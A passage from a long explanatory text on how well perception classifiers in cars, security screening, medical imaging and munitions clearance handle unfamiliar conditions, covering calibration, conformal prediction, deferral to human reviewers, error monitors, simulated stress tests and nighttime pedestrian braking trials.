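|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
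| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted photographs, but its error grew quickly as distortion increased, because a temperature fitted to clear images is too small for badly blurred ones. Ensembles performed best under distortion. Size alone did not explain their advantage, since doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong distortion. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ones.

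Temperature scaling, which corrects a model's probabilities using familiar data, can increase calibration error on altered data. Ovadia and colleagues randomly altered a set of online advertising records and found a median calibration error of 0.097 without temperature scaling and 0.113 with it.

These figures are for familiar classes in altered photographs, and new classes were harder. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 classes absent from training. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

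*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found a different pattern in current image models, which tend to be underconfident on familiar photographs and often become better calibrated under shift. This could happen even if their confidence doesn't change. For example, if a model reports 70% confidence but is right 80% of the time, a shift that lowers its accuracy to 72% improves its calibration. If its accuracy then fell below 70%, it would be overconfident.

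Calibration error is an average over all inputs, so a classifier could be well calibrated overall and still overconfident about pedestrians in fog, if it is underconfident about something more common.

### Camera and laser systems in cars

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested two detectors, one using cameras and the other lidar, that draw three-dimensional boxes around road users and other objects. They fitted the corrections on 40% of a validation set from nuScenes, a collection of urban driving recordings, and tested on the remaining 60%. They repeated the test with ten kinds of simulated corruption, such as snow, at three levels of severity.

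Calibration error here is the gap, in percentage points, between a box's confidence and the share of boxes with that confidence that match a real object. Isotonic regression, one of the corrections, fits a rising step function that maps the detector's confidence to the observed share of correct boxes.

| Correction | Camera: ordinary | Camera: corrupted | Lidar: ordinary | Lidar: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
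| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling, all classes together | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Temperature scaling, each class separately | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression, each class separately | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, adjusted for unfamiliar features | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The last row shows the method that Beemelmanns and colleagues propose, which also accounts for how rare an object's features were in training. It improved calibration under corruption only slightly. Fitting a separate correction for each class made a much larger difference. For the camera detector under corruption, isotonic regression had an error of 12.0 with all classes together and 7.4 with each class fitted separately. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that under corruption the standard corrections give results close to those with no correction, but this is true mainly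 of the versions that pool the classes.

The adjustment helped more in a test with a real change of location. The camera detector was trained and calibrated in Boston, and its error in Singapore was 10.1 without correction, 5.1 with isotonic regression and 3.6 with the adjustment. Beemelmanns and colleagues call this a semantic shift, but covariate shift is the better term because the classes were the same in both cities.

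Ensembles and dropout did no better than the uncorrected detectors on ordinary data. An ensemble of six had an error of 9.1 for the camera and 16.0 for lidar, and it also detected objects less accurately. The software must match boxes from different networks that belong to the same object, and it often merged neighbouring traffic cones or barriers. Ovadia and colleagues classified whole images, which requires no such matching.

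None of these error figures include missed objects, because when the detector draws no box around a pedestrian, there is no confidence score to compare with the truth.

Results for pixel labels are mixed too. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) compared 39 configurations of dropout, altered copies of the input image and earlier video frames on real and simulated street scenes. Some configurations improved on a plain network by around 75%, while others were much worse, depending on the network, the dataset and the task. Combining several methods was most promising for calibration but otherwise did not beat simpler options. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), an ensemble of four segmentation networks gave the best results on most measures for driving images.

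Ensembles have done badly on unknown road obstacles. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (2025) lists an FPR95 on LostAndFound-NoKnown of 82.0% for an ensemble and 35.6% for dropout, compared with the 33.2% given earlier for MSP and 21.6% for softmax entropy. The methods may not all use the same underlying network, which would make the comparison less fair. The evidential networks in the same paper ranged from 17.6% to 56.8%, depending on how the developers weighted the terms of the training loss.

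### A cut-off with a guaranteed miss rate

Unlike these methods, split conformal prediction guarantees an error rate, under one condition. It works with any classifier that produces a score. The developer needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.

Suppose a developer has 99 real hazards for calibration and permits a miss rate of 5%. The procedure is:

1. For each of the 99 hazards, calculate the score s = 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability that the object is a hazard. A high score means that the classifier did not find this hazard convincing.
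2. Put the scores in order from lowest to highest and take the 95th as the cut-off.
3. Flag every new object whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the 95th score is 0.88, the system flags everything with a p of at least 0.12.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, give the general formula. With n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where

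k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.

If a hundredth hazard comes from the same source as the other 99, the 100 hazards are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. The new hazard is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The system misses it only if its score is above the cut-off, which requires a rank from 96 to 100. If there are no ties, the probability of a miss is 5%.

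This argument holds even for a poor classifier. Such a classifier gives many real hazards a low p, which raises the cut-off, so the system keeps the same miss rate but flags more harmless objects.

The number of calibration hazards limits how low a miss rate the method can guarantee. The developer needs at least 19 hazards for a miss rate of 5% and at least 999 for 0.1%, because with fewer, k is larger than n. The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With a single set of 99 hazards, the true miss rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%.

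A second cut-off, calibrated on harmless objects, turns the scores into label sets. An object can then receive the label "hazard", "harmless", both or neither, and the system can send objects with both labels or neither to a person.

Many studies pool all classes in one calibration set, which guarantees only that the predicted label set contains the true label in a chosen share of all cases, such as 90%. This is called marginal coverage, and it is of little use for rare hazards. If one object in 100,000 is a hazard, a system that labels everything harmless includes the true label 99.999% of the time while missing every hazard.

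### When the calibration hazards are no longer representative

Suppose that 10% of the hazards at a checkpoint are plastic pistols of a kind absent from the calibration set, and that the classifier gives all of them a p of 0.03. This is below the limit of 0.12, so the system misses them all. If it still misses 5% of the familiar hazards, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. If all the hazards were these pistols, it would be 100%. The rank calculation no longer applies, because a plastic pistol is much more likely than the other hazards to have the highest score. The developer could not detect this problem from the 99 calibration scores, because none of them came from a pistol of this kind.

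A change of hospital can have a similar effect. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. Coverage met its target on test images from the same clinics but fell short on images from two others. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage. Changing only the mix of tumour and healthy images also broke the coverage guarantee, because they had calibrated both classes together. With a separate cut-off for each class, a change in base rate alone does not break the guarantee.

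Sharma and Dutta measured coverage for each class. They calibrated three vision-language models on ImageNet photographs for 90% coverage and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. Average coverage fell only to about 86%, but 10 to 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0%. With 50 sketches per class, chance alone would put almost no class below 70%.

Separate cut-offs for each class raised the worst class's coverage on ordinary photographs from about 20% to between 52 and 55%, but helped little on sketches. Neither accuracy nor confidence on the photographs predicted which classes would fail. Even with a stricter target of 99.9%, one model's worst class reached only 31% coverage, although its label sets contained 453 of the 1,000 labels on average.

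Some versions of the method recover part of the guarantee. Weighted conformal prediction addresses covariate shift by giving each calibration example the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

If night scenes make up 10% of the calibration hazards but 50% of the hazards encountered in use, each night scene gets a weight of 5 and each day scene a weight of about 0.56. The cut-off moves to the score that covers 95% of the total weight, including the weight of the new object. Reweighting restores the guarantee if the weights are right and night hazards look the same as before. It cannot help with a new kind of hazard, because the calibration set has no examples of it.

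*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) adapts the method to an unknown mixture of known groups. The adapted method kept its coverage as the mixture of 26 groups varied, while a version designed for the worst group produced far larger label sets than necessary. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrated with unlabelled images from the new conditions, using the classifier's own guesses as labels. This recovered some of the lost coverage but also produced larger label sets. If the classifier confidently mislabels a new hazard, the mistake presumably carries over into the calibration.

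Online versions adjust the permitted miss rate after each hazard. A common rule is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

where α is the target, γ sets the size of the steps, and miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.0095 and a caught hazard raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when the system misses one hazard in 20. This works without exchangeability, but it controls only the long-run average, so the system can miss many hazards before it adapts.

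*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a COVID-19 case study with tabular data in which models' coverage ranged from 84% to 99.9% in validation and from 12% to 100% later. An online version of conformal prediction restored average coverage, but its label sets became much less informative.

Online adjustment also requires someone to discover the hazards that the classifier missed. A crew that digs up every item on part of a range will find the shells its classifier labelled as scrap, but checkpoint staff usually don't find out about a weapon that got through.

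### Sending difficult cases to a person

Chow's rule, named after the computer scientist C. K. Chow, sets the best point for abstention when all errors are equally costly. Let C_err be the cost of an error and C_man, as before, the cost of an error-free review. Deciding automatically has an expected cost of (1 − max_k p_k) × C_err, so the system should defer the case when

1 − max_k p_k > C_man / C_err

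If an error is weighted 50 times as heavily as a review, the system defers any case whose most likely class has a probability below 98%. The two thresholds derived earlier extend this rule to cases where misses and false alarms have different weights.

A risk-coverage curve shows, for every possible confidence threshold, the share of cases that the system decides itself (coverage) and the error rate among them (risk). Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 objects, 40 of them on the 200 objects with the lowest confidence. Deferring those 200 lowers the risk from 5% to 1.25% at a coverage of 80%.

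A classifier can have a low risk of error on the cases it decides while leaving most of the work to people. For example, a classifier might screen 10,000 bags, 20 of which contain weapons. It passes 1,000 bags without review, including one with a weapon, and sends the other 9,000 to officers. Its risk, the share of passed bags that contain a weapon, is 0.1%, so a vendor could advertise 99.9% accuracy. But passing 1,000 bags at random would have given a risk of only 0.2%, and the officers still have to find 19 weapons. If they miss a fifth of those, about five of the 20 weapons get through. A useful test report therefore includes the share of cases deferred and the combined miss rate of the classifier and the officers.

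Conformal label sets are a poor way to choose which cases to automate. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a two-class system can reach 90% coverage by giving both labels to 90% of cases and a single wrong label to the rest. If only the single-label cases were automated, every automated decision would be wrong. They instead recommend a procedure that uses calibration data to find a confidence threshold above which accuracy reaches a chosen level with high probability. This procedure also assumes that the calibration data resemble the cases in use.

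Abstention also fails when the classifier confidently misclassifies an object. In the earlier example, a miss counts as 1,000 times as bad as a review, so the system passes anything with less than a 0.1% probability of being a hazard. If a flat explosive looks so much like a laptop that the classifier gives it a 0.05% probability, the system passes it without review. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would also send most ordinary laptops to review. Averaging several networks helps only if some of them disagree with the low estimate.

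### Detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar objects

A monitor that decides when to defer can look for inputs outside the training distribution or for inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) calls the second group "out-of-model-scope". The two groups overlap only partly, because classifiers mislabel some familiar inputs and label some unfamiliar ones correctly.

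Suppose a classifier gets 45 of 900 familiar objects wrong and 40 of 100 unfamiliar objects wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would defer all 100 for review. This would catch 40 errors, but it would waste 60 reviews on correct classifications and miss the 45 errors on familiar objects. A perfect error detector would defer exactly the 85 misclassified objects.

Most benchmarks with new classes can't separate unfamiliar inputs from misclassified ones, because an object that fits none of the listed classes always gets a wrong label. But a classifier with only the labels "hazard" and "harmless" can be right about a new object, such as an unfamiliar type of pistol that it labels a hazard. The label may well be correct under covariate shift too. Li and colleagues argue that for mild changes, such as a scan from another hospital, classifying the input correctly is often more useful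 than flagging it as different.

In experiments on popular datasets, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that very good detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They also found that detection performance did not show which monitor was best at catching errors. A comparison by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, supports the second point. A single network was highly competitive at identifying its own mistakes on ImageNet photographs, but on textures and wildlife photographs, deep ensembles and several other methods clearly outperformed it at detecting unfamiliar images. Evidential networks did poorly on both tasks.

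The error-detection test in *probly* used familiar photographs, so it doesn't show which method would find errors in fog or at a new checkpoint. It also averaged accuracy over all possible deferral rates, including rates so high that hardly any decisions are automatic, but an operator who can review 5% of bags needs to know the accuracy at that rate.

For decisions about individual objects, the operator needs to detect the classifier's errors, giving misses more weight than false alarms. Unfamiliarity matters here only as a sign of a possible error, but it is often the only sign available for a new kind of object, because nobody has yet recorded the classifier's mistakes on it. Unfamiliarity scores are also useful for maintenance. If they rise across a whole site, the operator has a reason to collect new labelled examples and recalibrate, even if most decisions are still correct.

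*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) combines the two approaches in a control system. The designers specify how large a perception error the controller can tolerate. A monitor uses an unfamiliarity score to predict when the error will exceed that limit, and the system then switches to a fallback plan. Because the monitor targets errors that affect the vehicle's safety, a strange but harmless image need not trigger the fallback. The switch still depends on the score, so a familiar-looking object that the network misreads would not trigger it.

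## Stress tests in simulation, on altered images and on test tracks

Recordings from ordinary use contain few of the conditions in which a classifier is likely to fail, so stress tests create them. Testers can alter recorded images, search a simulator for situations that cause a failure, or drive a real car towards a dummy on a test track.

### Graded damage to images and laser scans

ImageNet-C is the historical model for tests on altered images. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it from ordinary ImageNet photographs (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019). It applies 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 alterations (*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The correct labels stay the same, so any fall in accuracy comes from the damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose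 common kinds of damage rather than worst-case changes designed to fool a network. Compared with their accuracy on clean photographs, newer networks lost almost as much as AlexNet, a much older network.

A test suite for driving has to alter several sensors at once. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes how nuScenes-C does this. Simulated fog changes the camera image and removes lidar points depending on their distance. Rain removes points at random and shifts others, snow adds false points, and night affects only the camera. Robo3D, the lidar suite in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026), adds faults in the sensor itself, such as crosstalk and incomplete echoes.

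Severity levels are partly arbitrary. For lidar, *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) sets easy, medium and hard fog at 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. If these are attenuation rates per metre, as is usual in such models, they correspond to visibility of about 600, 150 and 50 metres. Lidar snow is set by snowfall rate, while camera snow uses preset levels from an image library, so "hard" snow may not represent the same weather for both sensors.

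Robo3D's main measure is the mean corruption error, which compares a network's errors with those of a fixed baseline network. For corruption type i at severity levels l,

CE_i = Σ_l (1 − Acc_(i,l)) / Σ_l (1 − Acc_base,(i,l))

and the final score is the average over all types. If a network's error in fog is 30%, 40% and 50% at three severities, and the baseline's is 40%, 50% and 60%, the CE for fog is 120/150, or 80%. This looks like progress, but the network still gets half the scene wrong in the thickest fog.

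Scores from different test suites are hard to compare. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) uses published results only as context, because the recipes, severities and evaluation software differ. Pooled scores can also hide differences between corruptions. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), each lidar scan received one of six corruptions, and all the scans were scored together. Average precision on one dataset rose from 62.2 to 67.1 for one detector, but the pooled figure doesn't show whether it improved on all six corruptions or only some.

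A classifier can also seem robust because it hardly uses the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a benchmark for vision-language models with 20,498 questions about driving scenes and 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption, and text with no image. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) points out that "Going Straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of one group of questions about the car's behaviour. A model that always gives this answer scores about 78.6% in clear weather and in thick fog, and the text-only setting reveals the problem because the score stays the same without an image. According to *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), DriveBench showed that models depend considerably on expectations learned from language when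 the images are poor.

### Whether artificial changes predict natural ones

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 conditions. These included artificial shifts, among them 38 types of corruption, and natural shifts, which used unmodified images. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by closely repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

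They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one network falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted images, although it lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary network with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is how far a network exceeds that expectation:

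ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_standard)

Effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24), and resistance to worst-case attacks showed almost no correlation with it (r = −0.05). Robustness to some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average across corruptions did, but training on images with altered brightness didn't improve natural robustness much. Training on larger and more varied collections of images helped most, but even in the best case it only reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

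Later work is more favourable to artificial tests. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that a carefully chosen set of corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts better than the existing suites do. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examined segmentation networks trained on the Cityscapes street photographs. Their average scores on artificial corruptions correlated very strongly with their scores on ACDC, a set of real street images in adverse conditions, and their scores on the worst corruption correlated even more strongly. The paper concludes that researchers do not need to collect shifted images in the wild.

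That conclusion goes too far. The 2025 comparison used raw scores, and a generally better network tends to score higher on both tests. Taori and colleagues removed that effect. The two studies also used different natural shifts, and artificial fog resembles real fog more than it resembles a new collection of ordinary photographs. The 2025 result is useful to a developer choosing between two networks for bad weather. But the correlation could be perfect even if every network did 20 points worse in real fog than in artificial fog, so it cannot replace measuring the miss rate in real fog. It also doesn't show that training a network on artificial fog improves its performance in real fog.

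### Accuracy on the line

The curve β worked well because accuracy before and after a shift often follows a regular pattern across networks. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied this pattern with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, after converting both with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line:

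Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(acc_familiar) + b

With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would have about 82% accuracy after the shift, and one with 99% would have about 95%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNetV2, 99.0% for artificial fog on CIFAR-10 and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10 and its reproductions, even old methods such as nearest-neighbour classification followed the same line as neural networks. Training on more examples from the familiar distribution moved a model along the line but not above it.

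Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. In it, two classes form round Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one that any given classifier uses to separate the classes, so this movement has little effect. The changes in distance and spread affect every linear classifier in the same way, and the line has a slope of α/γ.

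The assumptions also imply when the pattern should fail. If the familiar clouds are stretched in some directions, adding equal noise in all directions changes their shape, which affects classifiers differently if they rely on different directions. Consistent with this, the line explained only 44% of the variation in a CIFAR-10 experiment with equal noise in all directions, but 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs. The pattern can also fail if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the classifier, such as a smuggler who tries several ways of hiding a weapon from one type of scanner.

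In the most worrying exception, Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital absent from training. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and artificially varying the training images only reduced it. Staff choosing a model by its accuracy at the familiar hospitals could have picked one that did no better than chance at the new hospital.

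Even where the line holds, a developer needs labelled images from the new conditions to find its slope and position. The line also describes accuracy only on known classes, so it cannot predict how a classifier will label a new kind of object. When hazards are rare, overall accuracy hardly reflects the miss rate.

### Searching for the most likely failure

A corruption suite applies the same damage whatever the system does. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to find disturbances that make one particular system fail. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to software that detects vehicles in lidar scans, tracks them and predicts their paths. The search works as follows:

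1. Start a recorded or simulated scene.
2. At each time step, choose a disturbance a, such as a pattern of lidar points removed by rain, and give the altered data to the system.
3. Add log p(a) to the reward, where p(a) is the probability of that disturbance. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost more.
4. Stop if the system fails. If the scene ends without a failure, subtract a large penalty.
5. Repeat the scene many times and favour choices that led to higher rewards.

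Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest total reward belongs to the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

In one scene, Delecki and colleagues let the search remove lidar points from a car that was turning left. Their model made removing a point nine times less likely than leaving it in place, so the search learned to remove as few as possible. Removing 15 points at one moment turned the car's detected heading by almost 180 degrees, and the software then predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. An older attack method removed 112 points and made the car undetectable.

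The researchers then simulated rain in 123 scenes recorded in clear weather. They counted a failure when the system lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres or badly mispredicted its path. In heavy rain, the search found failures in 51% of the scenes, compared with 25% for random sampling. In lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%. These percentages count scenes in which a failure was found, so they don't measure how likely the system is to fail on a rainy drive.

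*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial trucking software in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by itself rules out only collision rates above about 0.15%. After training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which repeatedly retrained a generative model on the noise that brought the vehicles closest together, caused collisions in nine of 300 runs.

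The first method found more collisions, but it used noise that was far less likely to occur. Its failures also all followed a similar pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. The nine collisions from the second method were more varied and more plausible. In four of them, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

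### Estimating a rare failure probability

To turn guided runs into a probability, the tester has to correct for the guidance. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, did this with importance sampling. Random sampling needs roughly 1/(pε²) runs to estimate a probability p with a relative error of ε. For p = 1 in 100,000 and an error of 10%, that is ten million runs. Their alternative has these steps:

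1. Define a base distribution P₀ of ordinary traffic, including the positions, speeds and behaviour of other vehicles.
2. Draw scenarios from a search distribution P_θ, which starts out the same as P₀, and simulate them.
3. Select the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 1%.
4. Adjust P_θ so that scenarios like these become more common, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, draw fresh scenarios from the chosen P_θ. Weight each failure by its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability under the search.

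With N fresh runs x_i, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ_(failures) p₀(x_i) / p_θ(x_i)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 guided runs fail, and each of those scenarios is 10,000 times as common under the search distribution as in ordinary traffic. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001, so the estimated failure rate in ordinary traffic is 200 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 20 per million.

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway with five other vehicles. They estimated how often a lidar-based driving program would come within 0.14 seconds of a collision, measured from the centre of the car:

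| Sampling | Runs in the estimate | Dangerous events per million runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Random | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Guided | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

The smaller random sample has a large error because it contained only two dangerous events. The guided sample was as precise as about 250,000 random runs, but learning the search distribution had already taken 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Random sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million, so for this one estimate the search used more runs than it saved.

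Guided sampling was more worthwhile for a camera-based program, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. The search took 20,000 runs, and the 50,000 guided runs that followed gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 per million for the same number of random runs. But if the guided distribution P_θ rarely produces some kind of accident, the estimate will probably be too low, and the standard error may not reflect this.

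### Simulated and real sensors

A probability estimated in simulation applies to the simulated world. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is meaningful only if the base distribution of traffic is accurate, although their search can still find dangerous situations when it isn't.

Test results can also be misleading because simulated sensor data differ from real data. A classifier trained on real photographs may miss a computer-generated pedestrian because of how the simulator draws skin and clothing, or detect one because the simulated camera has no dirt on its lens. Delecki and colleagues avoided part of this problem by adding simulated rain to real lidar scans, using a physical model of how drops absorb and reflect laser light. However, the car in a recorded scene cannot respond to what its software detects, so the test doesn't show whether losing track of a vehicle would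 lead to a crash.

Warner and colleagues left out the sensors and instead added noise to the estimated position of the other vehicle. At a distance of 50 metres along the road, the noise had a standard deviation of 2 metres. They treat this as the most that a safety specification would allow, so a truck whose sensors meet the specification should do at least as well. That argument covers errors in position, but not a classifier that fails to detect the vehicle or mistakes it for a shadow. Warner and colleagues say they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality.

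A failure in simulation is therefore proof about the simulated system, and a reason to look for the same failure with real equipment.

### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Track tests use real sensors and brakes. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from 2023 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars. Each drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin moving across a crosswalk in the dark.

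The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Lighting at the crosswalk was 0, 10 or 20 lux, and the mannequin started from either side of the road. These made 24 conditions with low beams, and Kidd and Spivey added two with high beams and black clothes. They ran up to three trials per condition and stopped early once it was clear whether a car responded.

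The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of 55 trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Subaru Forester in 2% of 53, a single collision. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed. With low beams, the results for the Honda and the Mazda were:

| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
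|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips, which make a person easier for human drivers to recognise. At 10 lux, the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for black clothes, while the Honda slowed a little for black clothes but not at all for the jacket.

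Kidd and Spivey suggest the software may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human shape, but they say the cause is unclear. The test measures the whole braking system, so it cannot isolate the classifier's effect. Outsiders also don't know whether the manufacturers' training data included people in such clothing. Road workers usually wear strips on bright fluorescent material, which might give a different result. The collision percentages don't estimate risk on the road, because the experiment gave unusual outfits as much weight as ordinary ones.

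A newer track test by the motoring organisation AAA also found large differences between cars. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, cars avoided the pedestrian at night in 60% of tests in 2025, up from none in 2019. When the pedestrian wore the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear, results ranged from better avoidance to no detection at all. Both experiments changed the appearance of a familiar class, so neither tested how the cars would respond to an unfamiliar object such as a fallen machine part.

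### What a failure proves and what a pass covers

A single repeatable collision on a track disproves the claim that a car will stop for pedestrians in those conditions, but it doesn't show how often such collisions happen or whether another car would have the same weakness. A collection of one system's failures can also be a poor test for other systems. Taori and colleagues give the example of ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate networks, each percentage point gained on ordinary ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A, so the photographs were especially hard for networks like ResNet-50.

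A pass is evidence only about the factors that the testers varied, within the range they tried. Before the 2025 experiment, the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's standard night test. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the rating was no evidence of how the car would respond to reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey warn that using standard mannequins may even encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly around those mannequins.

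Factors can interact, so testing each one separately doesn't solve this. More light helped the Mazda detect a pedestrian in black but not one in white. The Honda slowed less for a pedestrian in white at 20 lux than at 10, so good results at two light levels would not guarantee a good result between them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since adding four speeds and four body sizes to the 24 low-beam conditions would produce 384 conditions and still cover only pedestrians on a crosswalk.

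## Blind field trials with buried munitions

A track test covers only the conditions that the testers thought to create. A former firing range already contains metal from years of military training, and researchers can dig up each piece to identify it. They can therefore measure both a classifier's misses and its false alarms in real soil with real scrap.

*The UXO Classification Demonstration at Former Camp Butner, NC* (Cazares, Tuley and Ayers, 2011) cites a 2003 study by the Defense Science Board, a US military advisory body, which found that more than 99% of the objects crews dug up were harmless, and that digging up harmless objects could account for as much as 75% of the cost of a clean-up. Crews still treat every object as if it were live, because a single unexploded shell left behind could go off decades later and kill a farmer or a builder. Beran and colleagues quote an estimate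 that clearing the contaminated sites in the United States would cost $52 billion with handheld metal detectors and $16 billion with advanced classification.

### Fitting a model to the signal

The physical model that the software fits to each recording usually treats the buried object as a dipole, in effect a small magnet that lasts only as long as currents flow in the metal. If B is the instrument's field at the object, the strength and direction of this magnet at time t after the field switches off are

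m(t) = R · diag(L₁(t), L₂(t), L₃(t)) · Rᵀ · B

where R describes the object's orientation and L₁, L₂ and L₃ are its polarizabilities. The software starts with a guess at the object's position, orientation and polarizabilities and calculates the signal that such an object would produce. It compares this with the recording and adjusts the guess until the two match as closely as possible.

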